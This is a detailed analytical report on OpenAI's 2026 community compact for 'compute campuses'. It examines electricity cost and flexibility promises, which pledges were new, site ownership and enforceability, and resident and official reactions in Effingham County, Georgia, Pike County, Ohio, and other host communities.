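OpenAI has already accepted this kind of arrangement in Georgia. EconoTimes reports that Georgia Power can cut the electricity it delivers to the planned Effingham County campus by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. That is just under a third of the 3.2 gigawatts the site will eventually need. It is less clear whether the compact extends this to every future campus. Deutscher lists using less power when demand is high among OpenAI's general pledges, while EconoTimes mentions only the Georgia agreement and the policy proposal.

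Flexibility could reduce the market costs that the payment promise seems to leave out. If PJM could count on a campus to cut its power use when demand peaks, it would need to buy less capacity, and the capacity price could fall for everyone. But if a campus connected early and then kept running at full power during a shortage, other customers would face a greater risk of blackouts.

The rules for this are still unsettled. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported that in June, data center companies and utilities were both looking for common operating guidelines. A workable rule would have to state how much power a campus must give up, for how many hours a year, and with how much notice. It would also need a penalty for noncompliance or a way for the grid operator to cut the power itself.

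### Why OpenAI says "compute campus"

"Compute" is the AI industry's word for computing power, and developers have long used "campus" for a site with several data center buildings. OpenAI mostly wrote "data center" when it announced the Ohio project in August, but in November it put "compute campus" in the title of its policy blueprint. Critics soon mocked the term.

OpenAI argues that the name describes a role in the local economy that extends beyond the buildings, Sataua reports. A warehouse needs few workers once it is finished, but OpenAI says an AI site uses specialized equipment and replaces its hardware repeatedly, which can create lasting demand for skilled workers and local suppliers.

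This is partly true, because companies do replace AI chips every few years and somebody has to install and maintain them. It is less clear how much of that work goes to local people, since the chips usually come from factories far away and specialist crews can travel from site to site. The blueprint's proposal to share purchasing plans early would give local firms a better chance at the rest, such as electrical work, piping and repairs.

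OpenAI forecasts that its Ohio site, with about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, will create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 long-term operating jobs. That is roughly 310 long-term jobs per gigawatt, which is few for the amount of power but still a lot of work for a rural county. The forecast for operating jobs may not include jobs at outside suppliers, on which much of OpenAI's argument depends. If OpenAI counted supplier jobs in its yearly reports and listed where the workers lived, residents could see whether each round of new hardware had brought them work.

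## How much of the compact was new, and was it a reply to the vote?

Most of the compact repeats promises OpenAI made between January and August 2026, or extends them from one site to all future campuses it owns and operates. The main additions are limits on nondisclosure agreements, financial assurance and published noise studies. OpenAI says it began this work well before the election, and its earlier announcements support that, but its global affairs chief presented the compact as a response to voters.

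### The Stargate Community plan

OpenAI made its first general promises to host communities in January 2026, in the *Stargate Community* plan. It said it would pay its own way on energy at every Stargate site, "so that our operations don't increase your electricity prices". Each site would have its own plan, shaped by local concerns. It also said it would prioritize closed-loop or low-water cooling, work with utilities on cutting power use when the grid was under stress, and open training academies for residents, starting in Abilene, Texas.

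In practice, partners often provided the money, though residents may not mind which company pays as long as they don't have to. In Wisconsin, the developers were to pay for all the power infrastructure through a special electricity rate. In Michigan, the project would pay for a new battery but draw the rest of its power from the utility's existing resources.

The promise about electricity was ambitious because it covered the effect on prices as well as who pays for equipment. It is also hard to check, since a household can't know what its bill would have been without the data center.

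### Promises in Georgia, Texas and Ohio

On July 22, OpenAI announced Project Camellia, a $20 billion campus in Effingham County, Georgia, near Savannah. In *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), OpenAI told residents that the project would not raise their electricity rates. It promised to pay the full cost of serving the campus, use closed-loop cooling and publish a yearly independent audit. It also offered $80 million in community benefits over the life of the project, on top of its taxes. OpenAI said residents' views would help shape a "Georgia Community Compact", so it was already using the word "compact" more than three months before the vote.

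Some of the money arrived before the election. WSB-TV's *OpenAI $4.8M grant provides student meals for Effingham County families* (2026) reports that the $4.8 million grant covers school breakfasts and lunches for the 2026–27 school year. That is about $340 for each of the county's 14,000 students. If OpenAI paid this every year, meals alone would use up the $80 million in less than 17 years. OpenAI also gave $2 million for trails in a new park, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Gives $2 Million for Effingham County's Atlas Park*.

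OpenAI will also receive tax relief from the county. The local industrial development authority approved it alongside a $90 million deal that would direct millions to the county and its schools, the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* reports. The $80 million is separate from OpenAI's taxes, but the relief presumably reduces those taxes. Even so, the county estimates that property taxes for the average homeowner will fall by 40%, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026).

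OpenAI made its next set of promises to Texas. On August 7, four days after Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data center projects waiting for a grid connection, OpenAI (2026) wrote to him that it was ready to meet his standards. In the letter, signed by Uday Ruddarraju, its chief technology officer for compute, OpenAI said these standards largely matched what it already did. It promised to pay the infrastructure costs of the projects it develops, use water carefully, and work with host communities on noise, light, traffic and the distance between buildings and neighbors. It also offered to provide information about the public incentives it receives.

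Much of the letter's wording is vague. For example, OpenAI said it would "work to support" new power generation, but it did not specify how many megawatts or say that it would build or pay for any power plants.

Ten days later, OpenAI joined a project in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. OpenAI valued the benefits for the county and the state at more than $160 million. The total has three parts:

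- $40 million from OpenAI for a community grant fund
- $40 million that SB Energy, which will build and own the data center, had already announced
- $84 million in credits for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, at $100 for each of about 844,000 students across Ohio

OpenAI therefore committed $40 million of its own new money to the local area, about a quarter of the total. The credits may be useful to students, but they are spread across the state and probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, since some students won't use them. Sataua reports that families in Pike County named childcare as a priority. OpenAI and SB Energy committed $6 million to it.

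OpenAI also promised to report yearly on hiring, community investment, water and energy in Pike County, and to create an "Ohio Community Compact" with specific measures. Its wording on electricity was narrower than in Georgia. OpenAI said the project would pay its own energy and infrastructure costs, and that SB Energy would not shift the cost of grid upgrades to other ratepayers. It did not say that rates would stay the same. That promise would have been harder to keep in Ohio, where household prices follow the PJM market.

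### The Georgia Power agreement

OpenAI's contract with the utility Georgia Power is the most detailed example of how its promises might work. Georgia's rules for customers of 100 megawatts or more let the utility require minimum payments and long contracts. Staff at the state's utility commission can object to a contract if it doesn't adequately protect existing customers.

The commission's staff nearly objected to the deal. Kann (2026), in *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center*, reported that the commission's director of utilities, Tom Bond, was planning an objection in mid-August unless Georgia Power agreed to changes. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had told residents that the commission's rules already kept the project's costs off their bills.

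The staff approved the contract on August 26, about an hour before the deadline. By then Georgia Power had promised that if OpenAI or another data center operator ended its contract early, the utility would not collect the lost revenue from other customers. *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026) reports that the utility must also tell the commission within 15 days if a large data center cancels.

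This promise protects households from one of the risks that OpenAI's compact addresses, but it comes from Georgia Power. If OpenAI left early and its exit payments were too small, the utility's owners would presumably absorb the loss.

Georgia Power also promised $15 a month of "downward pressure" on the average household bill from 2029 to 2031, up from an earlier promise of $8.50. Bills could still rise. If other costs added $20 a month, for example, the household would pay $5 more. Liz Coyle, who heads the consumer group Georgia Watch, said the benefits rested on "theoretical assumptions" and that costs could still shift to other customers in later proceedings.

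The agreement also lets Georgia Power cut the campus's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor at Georgia's Plant Vogtle. A full cut would leave the finished campus with 2,200 megawatts.

The cut may be smaller at first, because Georgia Power will deliver the power in phases between 2028 and 2032, and a campus drawing only 800 megawatts could not cut its use by 1,000.

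### Which promises were new

The table compares the compact with the January plan, the letter to Abbott and the announcements in Effingham and Pike counties. "Extended" means OpenAI had already made the promise for particular places and now applies it to all future campuses it owns and operates.

| Promise in the compact | Earlier version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for electricity and grid upgrades | In all four | Restated |
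| Prefer closed-loop or low-water cooling | In all four | Restated |
| Write a local compact for each campus | A plan for every Stargate site; compacts for Georgia and Ohio | Restated under a new name |
| Use less power when demand is high | January plan; Effingham | Restated |
| Publish yearly progress reports | Yearly audit in Effingham; yearly report in Pike | Extended |
| Forecast jobs, support training and report on hiring | Academies in the January plan; job forecast and hiring reports in Pike | Extended |
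| Fund local priorities | $80 million in Effingham; $40 million in Pike | Extended, without a sum |
| Publish construction plans and noise studies | A promise to manage noise in Texas | Mostly new |
| Provide financial assurance | None from OpenAI, though Georgia Power offered related protection | New |
| Limit NDAs with public officials | None | New |
| Name a local contact for the life of the campus | None | New |

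Deutscher also describes the promise to pay for electricity as a repeat of January's and the financial assurance as new. The assurance is probably worth more money than any of the other new promises.

The change on NDAs may matter more to residents who complained about secrecy. Seetharaman (2026) writes in *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centers* that OpenAI will "no longer" use them with public officials, which implies that it did before. She also reports that residents will be able to see how construction is likely to affect traffic, lighting and noise. In Texas, OpenAI had offered to manage these effects but had not promised to publish studies of them.

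In other ways the compact seems weaker than earlier commitments. It leaves out Stargate sites that partners build and own, which the January plan included. Effingham County was promised a yearly independent audit, but press accounts of the compact mention yearly reports and no outside auditor. They also mention a promise to pay costs, but not the January assurance that electricity prices would stay the same. OpenAI's offer to Texas to share information about public incentives appears in the blueprint as a proposal for governments, but is not among the company's own reported promises.

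OpenAI told Gioino that the compact was the first time it had put several existing pledges in writing. That is hard to reconcile with the January plan, the two county announcements and the letter to Abbott, which were all written documents. The compact did bring the promises together and apply them to places where OpenAI has not yet proposed anything. A town that OpenAI approaches in 2027 can point to one list from the start of negotiations.

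### What other companies had already promised

Microsoft had made similar promises before the compact, publishing commitments on electricity rates and water in January 2026. OpenAI welcomed those commitments in its Stargate Community plan because they apply to the AI campuses that Microsoft builds for OpenAI. Both companies promised to protect local customers from the cost of their data centers. The compact adds more on public reporting and on what happens if a project is canceled.

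Political pressure was already building by then. Ramesh, writing for the American Bazaar about OpenAI's January plan, described a push by the White House and a bipartisan group of governors to add generating capacity and slow price increases, partly by encouraging technology companies to fund new generation. The White House also had a ratepayer pledge for data centers, which it expanded in July, as Patel reported.

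In February, Anthropic made a commitment similar to OpenAI's, according to Deutscher. Anthropic announced it as a pledge to cover electricity price increases. Taken literally, this would cover any effect on the market price of power as well as the cost of power lines. On the day OpenAI published the compact, Google promised to pay all the electricity costs of a planned $17 billion data center in Wyoming, along with related grid upgrades.

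By November, it was becoming standard for large AI companies to offer to pay for power and grid upgrades. OpenAI's compact stood out more for the range of its promises and for OpenAI's request that governments make some of them compulsory for its competitors.

### Was the compact a response to the vote?

OpenAI gave two accounts of the timing, which differ in emphasis. In one, it told reporters that the work began before the vote. Seetharaman writes that the policies had been "in the works since August", and Gioino reports that OpenAI said the compact was months in the making. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*, also reports that OpenAI said it was working on the pledges before the vote.

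Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, wrote on LinkedIn on November 5 that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action", according to Sataua. Someone who read only that post could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had drawn up the compact because of the election results.

Three days earlier, Politico had published a memo by Lehane with a very different tone. *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the memo's warning to Democrats who might run for president. Lehane imagined an early campaign event at which candidates raise their hands to support a data center moratorium, and the US losing its lead in AI to China six months later because it lacks computing power. He wrote that this could be "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq". Many politicians who supported that war later regretted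 it, and their votes damaged some of their campaigns.

The memo also said that OpenAI's analysts had found likely Chinese influence operations in the US spreading claims on social media that AI construction was raising household electricity bills. Foreign accounts may well have posted such claims, but data centers have added to power costs in the PJM region.

Lehane cited his own polling, in which 66% of voters supported continued AI development, most of them with stronger safeguards, and 24% favored a pause. These figures are about AI in general, so they don't conflict with exit polls in which about three-quarters of voters opposed a data center near their homes.

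The memo and the compact are consistent as strategy, since a company that wants to avoid moratoriums has good reason to warn politicians against them and to offer towns better terms. But Lehane spoke about supporters of a moratorium quite differently in his two statements. On Monday he compared their position to a historic mistake, and on Thursday he said OpenAI needed to listen to voters, some of whom had just approved moratoriums in Maine.

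The earlier promises are the best evidence on timing because OpenAI published them on known dates. They show that OpenAI had settled much of the compact's content by August 17. The term "compute campuses", which some coverage treated as a rebrand after the election, was in Lehane's memo before the votes were counted. A company also probably could not write and approve a national set of commitments and a policy blueprint in two days.

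OpenAI was nevertheless responding to the same public opposition that later produced the November results. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order aimed at a one-year halt to new data centers by large technology companies. That month, Lehane told Axios that companies would win approvals only "if you're actually doing right by these communities". Abbott's grid order and the Georgia staff's threat to object followed in August, when OpenAI says it began work on the policies.

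Curi described the AI industry as "scrambling to repackage" its offer after the vote. For OpenAI, "repackage" fits the evidence better than "scrambling", since most of the promises already existed. The vote may still have affected when OpenAI released the compact and how Lehane presented it. The limits on NDAs and the financial assurance are harder to date, because neither appears in OpenAI's earlier announcements. Both address complaints that were common in Ohio well before November, so OpenAI could have thought of them before the vote. Only dated drafts could show when it added them.

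## Which sites does the compact cover, and who can enforce it?

The compact covers future US campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates. None of OpenAI's eight main US sites clearly meets that condition, though the planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, might. OpenAI made the promises voluntarily, and press accounts of the compact mention no penalty for breaking them. The promises become enforceable if OpenAI or a partner puts them in a contract, or if a government turns them into rules.

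### OpenAI's main sites and their owners

Other companies are developing most of the sites. Bisnow, a real estate news outlet, reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and its partners had come to use the name Stargate for a range of deals that give OpenAI computing capacity. Most details in the table come from OpenAI's announcements. Abilene's size comes from Compute Law Blog, which cites the research group Epoch AI. "January plan" means the promises OpenAI made in early 2026 for all Stargate sites.

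| Site | Owner or developer | Size and status | Does the compact apply? | Other OpenAI promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle is a partner | 1.2 gigawatts; running | No, the site already exists | January plan; letter to Texas governor |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle is a partner | In development in January | Apparently not | January plan; letter to Texas governor |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, with OpenAI | In development in January | Probably not | January plan; letter to Texas governor |
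| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle is a partner | In development in January | Apparently not | January plan |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital, for Oracle and OpenAI | Under construction in July | Apparently not | January plan |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage and Oracle | In development in January | Apparently not | January plan |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | About 8 gigawatts for computers; first 800 megawatts due in 2028 | No, SB Energy will own and operate it | Promises of August 2026; a local compact to follow |
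| Effingham County, Georgia | An OpenAI affiliate bought the land | 3.2 gigawatts, in phases from 2028 to 2032 | Unclear | Promises of July 2026; a local compact to follow |

Where partners own the buildings, residents can still point to the January plan. In Saline Township, for example, they can cite OpenAI's promise that its operations won't increase their electricity prices, but they can't claim the yearly noise studies in the compact. In Texas, OpenAI (2026) also offered the state and local communities "accurate and timely information" about its projects' electricity and water use.

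Effingham County is the site where the compact's coverage is hardest to determine. The Current's *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall* (2026) reports that Octans Georgia, an OpenAI affiliate, bought about 1,440 acres there. But in July, OpenAI said it still had to settle the project's financing and operating model. If it sold the buildings to investors and rented them back, it might no longer own the campus in the sense the compact requires. OpenAI also announced the project before it published the compact, so the campus may not count as a "future" one.

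To grant the tax break, the county's development authority would need to take back legal title to the land, though not control of it. This probably wouldn't change who runs the campus, but it shows why the compact needs a clear definition of "owns".

Ownership can also change after a company has made its promises. The environmental group NRDC (2026) and two other organizations described a Meta project in Louisiana in a letter to Georgia's utility commission. Meta won approval for three new gas plants partly by guaranteeing that ratepayers would not pay for the project. On the same day, according to the letter, Meta sold 80% of its ownership in a data center to a debt investor, which would let Meta leave in as little as four years. The press accounts don't cover what would happen to OpenAI's promises after a similar sale.

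### How much planned capacity the compact covers

The compact covers at most about a quarter of the capacity in this table, and possibly none. Abilene, Pike and Effingham total about 12.4 gigawatts. If the compact applies to Effingham, it covers 3.2 gigawatts, or 26% of the total.

The true share would be lower, because the total leaves out the other five sites. OpenAI's figure for Pike also covers only the power for the computers, so the site will need more electricity for cooling and other equipment.

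The share could rise if OpenAI builds and owns more of its sites. For now, whether the compact protects a town depends on who will own the campus, and residents may not learn that until late in the negotiations.

### Who could make a promise binding

A company's public promise is usually not a contract, because the town hasn't agreed to do anything in return. A local compact could become a contract if OpenAI and the local government both signed it and it set out specific duties and the consequences of breaking them. Otherwise, residents have to rely on other agreements and rules. The table lists the main ones and what is known about them in the two counties where OpenAI has promised local compacts.

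| Source of the duty | Who can enforce it | Effingham County | Pike County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility contract | The utility | A 25-year contract, with its text secret | None reported |
| Commission order | The state utility commission | Georgia's rules for large customers | AEP Ohio's tariff, if that utility serves the site |
| Development agreement | Whoever signed it with the developer | A memorandum with the development authority | SB Energy's $40 million community agreement |
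| Tax deal with repayment terms | The body that grants the tax break | A tax deal, but no repayment terms reported | None reported |
| State law | State officials and the courts | Bills to protect customers stalled in 2026 | A bill to require financial assurance has been proposed |

Residents are not parties to most of these agreements, so they usually can't go to court if OpenAI breaks one. They depend on the utility, the commission or local officials to act.

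Commission rules may be the strongest protection against the cost of failed projects. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) compared several ways to protect utilities and ratepayers from these costs and concluded that the new large-load tariffs were the "most potent legal and regulatory tool presently available". Such a tariff applies to every customer above a certain size, and a company can't withdraw from it as it could from a voluntary promise.

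### What is binding in Effingham County

OpenAI's contract with Georgia Power runs for 25 years and includes financial assurances. Under the state's rules, a large customer pays the normal price or a minimum bill, whichever is higher. A customer that leaves early owes the minimum bill for the rest of the contract.

NRDC and its partners had asked for a contract of at least 20 years, so the length meets one of their main demands, but utilities often take 30 years or more to pay off their equipment. The groups also wanted OpenAI to provide collateral as cash or a bank letter of credit, and to pay for at least 80% of the capacity it reserves. The public can't check whether the contract meets either of these demands because the entire contract is secret. Georgia Power says that publishing it would hurt the competitiveness of both companies and eventually hurt ratepayers.

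Peter Hubbard, a member of the state's five-member utility commission, has read the contract. He told the Effingham Herald (*OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward*) that he had sought stronger protections for households and small businesses. He compared the improved language to a promissory note, which is worth something only if the commission is "willing to enforce it". The commission may be more willing to do so now that it has a Democratic majority.

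The agreement with the county's development authority covers different promises. The Current's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026) describes a 26-page memorandum that commits OpenAI's affiliate to invest $4 billion and create 80 jobs in each of five phases, for a total of $20 billion and 400 jobs. OpenAI's announcement told residents that the project would create "thousands of construction and permanent on-site jobs". Most of those jobs are therefore a forecast that the authority could not enforce.

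The memorandum also leaves out the $80 million in community benefits. According to The Current, OpenAI raised its offer from $20 million to $80 million late in the talks, and a company vice president said the money would follow. OpenAI has since paid for school meals, but the authority could not use the memorandum to demand the rest.

OpenAI will make yearly payments in place of property taxes, at half the normal rate, for 15 years. On August 31 the authority approved an amendment that fixes the tax rate used to calculate those payments, so future cuts in local tax rates won't reduce them, the Effingham Herald reported. The payments also depend on the value of the campus, which OpenAI may hire its own appraiser to estimate, subject to the county's approval.

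The head of the authority estimates that OpenAI will pay about $870 million over the 15 years. If all of that is property tax at half the normal rate, the tax break is worth roughly the same amount, more than ten times the promised community benefits. The Current mentions no terms for recovering any of the tax break if OpenAI creates fewer jobs than it agreed to. The authority might still be able to ask for such terms, since as of late August it had not yet taken back title to the land.

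The county's most secure benefit is money it already has, because nobody will have to enforce a promise to get it. The authority had about $350 million in its account after the land sale and is using part of that to fund tax relief for residents.

### What is binding in Pike County

In Pike County, OpenAI has made promises about costs that another company will have to pay. OpenAI says SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. SB Energy will also pay for the grid upgrades and new transmission lines. If SB Energy didn't pay, residents could complain to OpenAI, but the utility and regulators would have to pursue SB Energy.

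OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available. If the project stopped halfway through construction, OpenAI might owe nothing for the unfinished part. The chipmaker NVIDIA will provide credit support for the land, power and building shells for the first 4.25 gigawatts, about half the project. That makes it more likely that SB Energy can pay its bills for that half. OpenAI's announcement mentions no similar support for the second half.

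The first 800 megawatts will mostly use existing equipment owned by AEP, the parent company of AEP Ohio. If AEP Ohio's large-load tariff applies, the customer will have to pay for at least 680 of those megawatts for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. That would be the most concrete protection for ratepayers in either county, because the tariff's terms are public.

SB Energy has also signed a memorandum with North America's Building Trades Unions on who will build the project. OpenAI has so far only promised its $40 million grant fund and yearly reports in an announcement. The planned Ohio Community Compact would be most useful if the county and SB Energy also signed it.

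### Would OpenAI's payments protect households?

OpenAI's promise to pay its own costs covers most of the new equipment a campus needs. Its financial assurance could also cover canceled projects if the guarantee is large enough, but neither commitment does much about higher market prices.

Suppose a region's existing customers need 100,000 megawatts of capacity, and a new 1,000-megawatt OpenAI campus raises the price of capacity from $300 to $305 per megawatt per day. Even if OpenAI pays the campus's entire capacity bill of about $111 million a year, the other customers will together pay about $183 million a year more than before.

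This matters most in Pike County, in the PJM region. Because the first 800 megawatts will mostly use existing equipment, OpenAI's partner, SB Energy, will have relatively few new lines to pay for. But the campus will add to demand in a market that is already short of reserves. OpenAI says later phases will need new power plants, including gas plants. If those plants start running before the computers or at the same time, they could limit the effect on prices. In its announcement, OpenAI assigns the cost of new transmission lines to SB Energy but doesn't specify who will pay for the plants.

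In Georgia, the main risk comes from how regulators divide the cost of new plants, and market prices matter less. In December 2025, Georgia Power and the staff of the state's Public Service Commission agreed on a plan to add 9,885 megawatts of supply, mostly for data centers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power, PSC staff strike deal to allow historic data center expansion* (2025). The commission later approved the plan.

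Georgia divides the cost of power plants among customer groups by their share of demand at each month's peak. NRDC and its partners warned that this method could assign households roughly half the cost of plants built for OpenAI. The concern is serious, but the figure doesn't show the net effect on bills, because OpenAI would also take over part of what households now pay for Georgia Power's older plants.

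The $15 a month in relief that Georgia Power promised households is based on a projection of $950 million a year in extra revenue from large customers, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. But that projection covers only 2029 to 2031. OpenAI's campus won't reach full power until 2032, and customers will be paying for the new plants long after that.

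OpenAI agreed to accept power cuts when demand is high, which could reduce the number of plants Georgia Power needs. Hubbard said every data center contract should include something similar.

### What voters enacted and what OpenAI offers

The November measures and the compact address many of the same complaints, but the measures mostly give voters or local governments control over a project, while the compact mostly gives residents information and money.

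| Subject | What voters decided | What the compact offers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Bans or limits in 17 measures, many of them at 25 megawatts | No size limit reported |
| Public votes | Required for large projects in Grove City, Ohio, and at one site in Janesville, Wisconsin | Consultation, but no vote |
| Delay | Six-month moratoriums in Maine | No pause reported |
| Guarantees | In Perry, Ohio, guarantees to the community from developers that want certain tax breaks | Guarantees that protect other electricity customers |
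| Noise | Limits for hyperscale data centers in Perry | Independent studies, but no maximum reported |
| Disclosure | Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review that included publishing more documents | Reports on water, power and hiring, and limits on NDAs |

The largest gap is over size. The Effingham campus would use 128 times the power a 25-megawatt limit allows, so changing its cooling or noise could not make it comply. OpenAI would have to either persuade voters to repeal the limit or build somewhere else.

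The two kinds of guarantee also cover different losses. Perry's measure protects the community itself. OpenAI's assurance would cover grid costs that ratepayers might otherwise have to pay, but a town left with a half-finished building might receive nothing from it.

The compact goes further on disclosure than the ballot measures do. Yearly figures for water and electricity would help even a town with strict limits, because officials need them to check whether a data center is complying. But OpenAI could presumably revise the compact on its own, while a city has to follow its charter until voters change it.

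### Can residents refuse a campus?

None of the reported terms gives residents a right to refuse a campus. OpenAI wrote that communities hosting its sites should have "a clear say", which falls short of a veto. The accounts of the compact mention no promise by OpenAI to withdraw from a town whose council or voters reject a project.

The compact doesn't take away any of residents' existing powers. A council can still refuse to rezone land, and voters can still challenge a rezoning where state law allows it. How much protection these powers give depends on the site.

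The land in Effingham County was already zoned for industry, so opponents had no rezoning to challenge. The development authority approved the memorandum on July 21, 2026. According to The Current, the authority had announced the meeting in an email to seven people and a notice on its own building. Three OpenAI representatives attended, but no members of the public did. OpenAI held its open house for residents two days later.

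Brandt Herndon, who runs the authority, was under a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI until July 13. The authority offered the tax break voluntarily, according to the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI’s Effingham data center moved forward without public input*. The authority had already approved the terms by the time residents could ask questions in public.

County commissioners still had to review the site plan, including the distance between the buildings and the property line. The review could change the design, but it was not a vote on whether the county wanted the campus.

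OpenAI had not yet published the compact, so its actions in Effingham County did not violate it. But the case shows that residents could reasonably use the compact to ask for a public meeting on the size of a campus and any proposed tax break. In Effingham County, such a meeting before July 21 would have let residents object before the authority voted.

### OpenAI's case for rules that cover everyone

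EconoTimes reports that OpenAI agrees voluntary promises are not enough and wants lawmakers to set rules for all developers. Those rules would also protect people living near data centers that other companies own, including most of the sites OpenAI uses.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that nobody can enforce the compact, since a company can't give a utility commission new powers. But OpenAI can strengthen its own promises without new laws. It could add the $80 million for Effingham County to the memorandum, publish the parts of its power contract that protect ratepayers, and sign local compacts that let a county recover money if OpenAI breaks its promises.

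OpenAI's policy blueprint would require some of this, including repayment terms in tax deals like Effingham's. None of the reported proposals would give residents a vote on whether to accept a campus or make developers compensate households for higher market prices.

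## How did residents, critics, officials and the industry receive it?

Residents near OpenAI's sites kept protesting after the company published the compact, but in local news reports they talked about the sites, not the compact. Critics of the announcement focused largely on the name "compute campus". Local officials in Georgia and Ohio moved OpenAI projects forward that month, while some newly elected politicians wanted binding rules or a pause in construction.

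### Effingham County, Georgia

County commissioners had planned to vote on OpenAI's site plan on November 3, the day of the election. Roger Burdette, whose district includes the site, wanted clearer assurances about noise and safety before the vote. The commission postponed the vote for two weeks, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026).

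The Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026) reports that commissioners approved the plan unanimously on November 17. By then OpenAI had extended a 20-foot earth bank and a strip of planting to dampen the sound, and had divided the campus into six buildings instead of four without adding floor space. *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reports that officials had challenged OpenAI to go beyond the county's design standards. Burdette said the new plan put him "much more at ease".

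OpenAI published the compact between the two meetings. Its reported terms include noise studies but no noise limit. The commissioners got changes to the site itself, probably because OpenAI needed their approval.

Opponents filled the room on November 17 and called out "shame, shame". Barbara Crowder, 89, told the commissioners, "I hate to leave this legacy for my family," and called the approval "a big sin". Nobody Van Brimmer quotes mentioned the compact. Opponents were also angry that local officials had kept the project secret for months before July, and promises about future sites can't undo that secrecy.

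Opponents have also filed three lawsuits, including one in November that alleges conspiracy and racketeering, and their write-in candidate received almost 1,000 votes in the midterms. None of this has stopped the project so far. OpenAI is preparing the land and plans to start construction in early 2027, after one more review.

The commission postponed a proposed moratorium until January, saying it needed to hear from towns in the county and refine the legal wording. It also discussed a zoning change, due for a vote on December 3, that would require a public meeting before the county approved a data center. Both measures concern future projects, not OpenAI's campus.

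Residents had made similar complaints at OpenAI's open house on July 23. Several hundred people came and more than 100 protested outside, according to *Hot topic, cool reception. Residents denounce proposed OpenAI data center* (Van Brimmer, 2026). Tom Jordan, who lives on the same road as the site, doubted that opponents could stop the project, but he wanted to slow it down and "get the best we can for our community".

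Another resident, Mike Melton, objected that officials had announced a plan to end property taxes on homes a week earlier without mentioning the data center that would help pay for it. "It's like they're trying to buy us off," Melton said. A local compact could help someone like Jordan, who wants better terms for a project that will probably go ahead, but it would do less for Melton, who might see a larger community fund as another attempt to buy support.

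OpenAI sent close to two dozen employees to the open house, offered AI training and held a job fair. Its representative Aaron McLear called the event a "great opportunity for us to get our vision across". The company said it wanted to do things differently in Georgia, its first data center project without another technology partner. But it had announced the project less than 36 hours before the open house, and many residents said the secrecy made them doubt that OpenAI really wanted their views.

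Opposition continued into the fall. In September, the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI Data Center concerns subdivision residents* (2026) described Raymond Carver and Elizabeth Fisher, who were fighting the project from a subdivision across the street from the site.

Some local people support the campus. Nick Dowling, an IT and AI consultant who came to the open house to apply for a job, urged skeptics to weigh the jobs, tax revenue and community investment. Burdette said in November that he often hears from constituents who support OpenAI and its contributions, such as free school lunches. Several people at the open house who described themselves as neutral refused to give their names because they feared harassment from opponents on social media. Supporters may also be less willing to speak publicly, so news reports may understate local support, though it is hard to say by how much.

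### Pike County, Ohio

On November 18, Pike County's commissioners approved a term sheet, a nonbinding outline of a deal, for the campus that SB Energy plans to build and OpenAI plans to lease. Six days later they held a public meeting about the term sheet. *Do our lives not matter?* (Salley, 2026) covers the meeting using a local activist's full recording.

The meeting lasted more than three and a half hours. Residents had three minutes each and talked about contaminated land, relatives who had died of cancer, letters from land buyers, water, noise and their homes. The site used to be a uranium enrichment plant, which explains some of these fears.

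The compact doesn't cover this site, and none of its reported promises deals with contaminated land. OpenAI could address contamination in the separate Ohio compact it has promised, for example by committing to publish independent soil and dust tests during construction.

John Oberle, a lawyer for the county, told residents that "nothing has been decided". He said the county had been negotiating with the company since July and that outreach so far consisted of more than 28,000 postcards and 25 open houses. The plans he presented call for up to 17 data centers, power plants with a total capacity of 10 gigawatts, and 25,000 to 30,000 construction workers. He acknowledged there would be "some disruption".

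Residents could reasonably object that the commissioners approved the term sheet before hearing from them. But nobody had signed a final agreement, so the county could still ask for different terms. Residents therefore had a chance to object in time, which people in Effingham County did not get.

### Saline Township and Doña Ana County

In Saline Township, Michigan, where Related Digital is building a data center for Oracle and OpenAI, the conflict was already bitter months before the compact. The township's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, tearfully announced her resignation at a meeting on May 13. She cited threats, including one to tar and feather her, according to 404 Media's *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats*.

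The companies broke ground on June 1. Michigan Public (2026) contrasted the developers' optimism at the ceremony with residents' and environmental groups' fears of irreversible harm. Residents had protested at local and state permit meetings and had sued.

The developers offered the area $14 million for the fire department, a farmland preservation trust and a community fund, according to WXYZ's *Oracle OpenAI Barn data center breaks ground in Saline Township*. The companies, including OpenAI, were also putting $10 million into a recreation center.

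Some residents did not want Oracle's money. When the company sought a property tax break in July, Tim Bruno said, "We don't want you, we don't want your money," according to WXYZ's *Saline Township board delays vote on Oracle tax abatement*. Oracle said the project would generate an average of more than $150 million a year in taxes for most of two decades.

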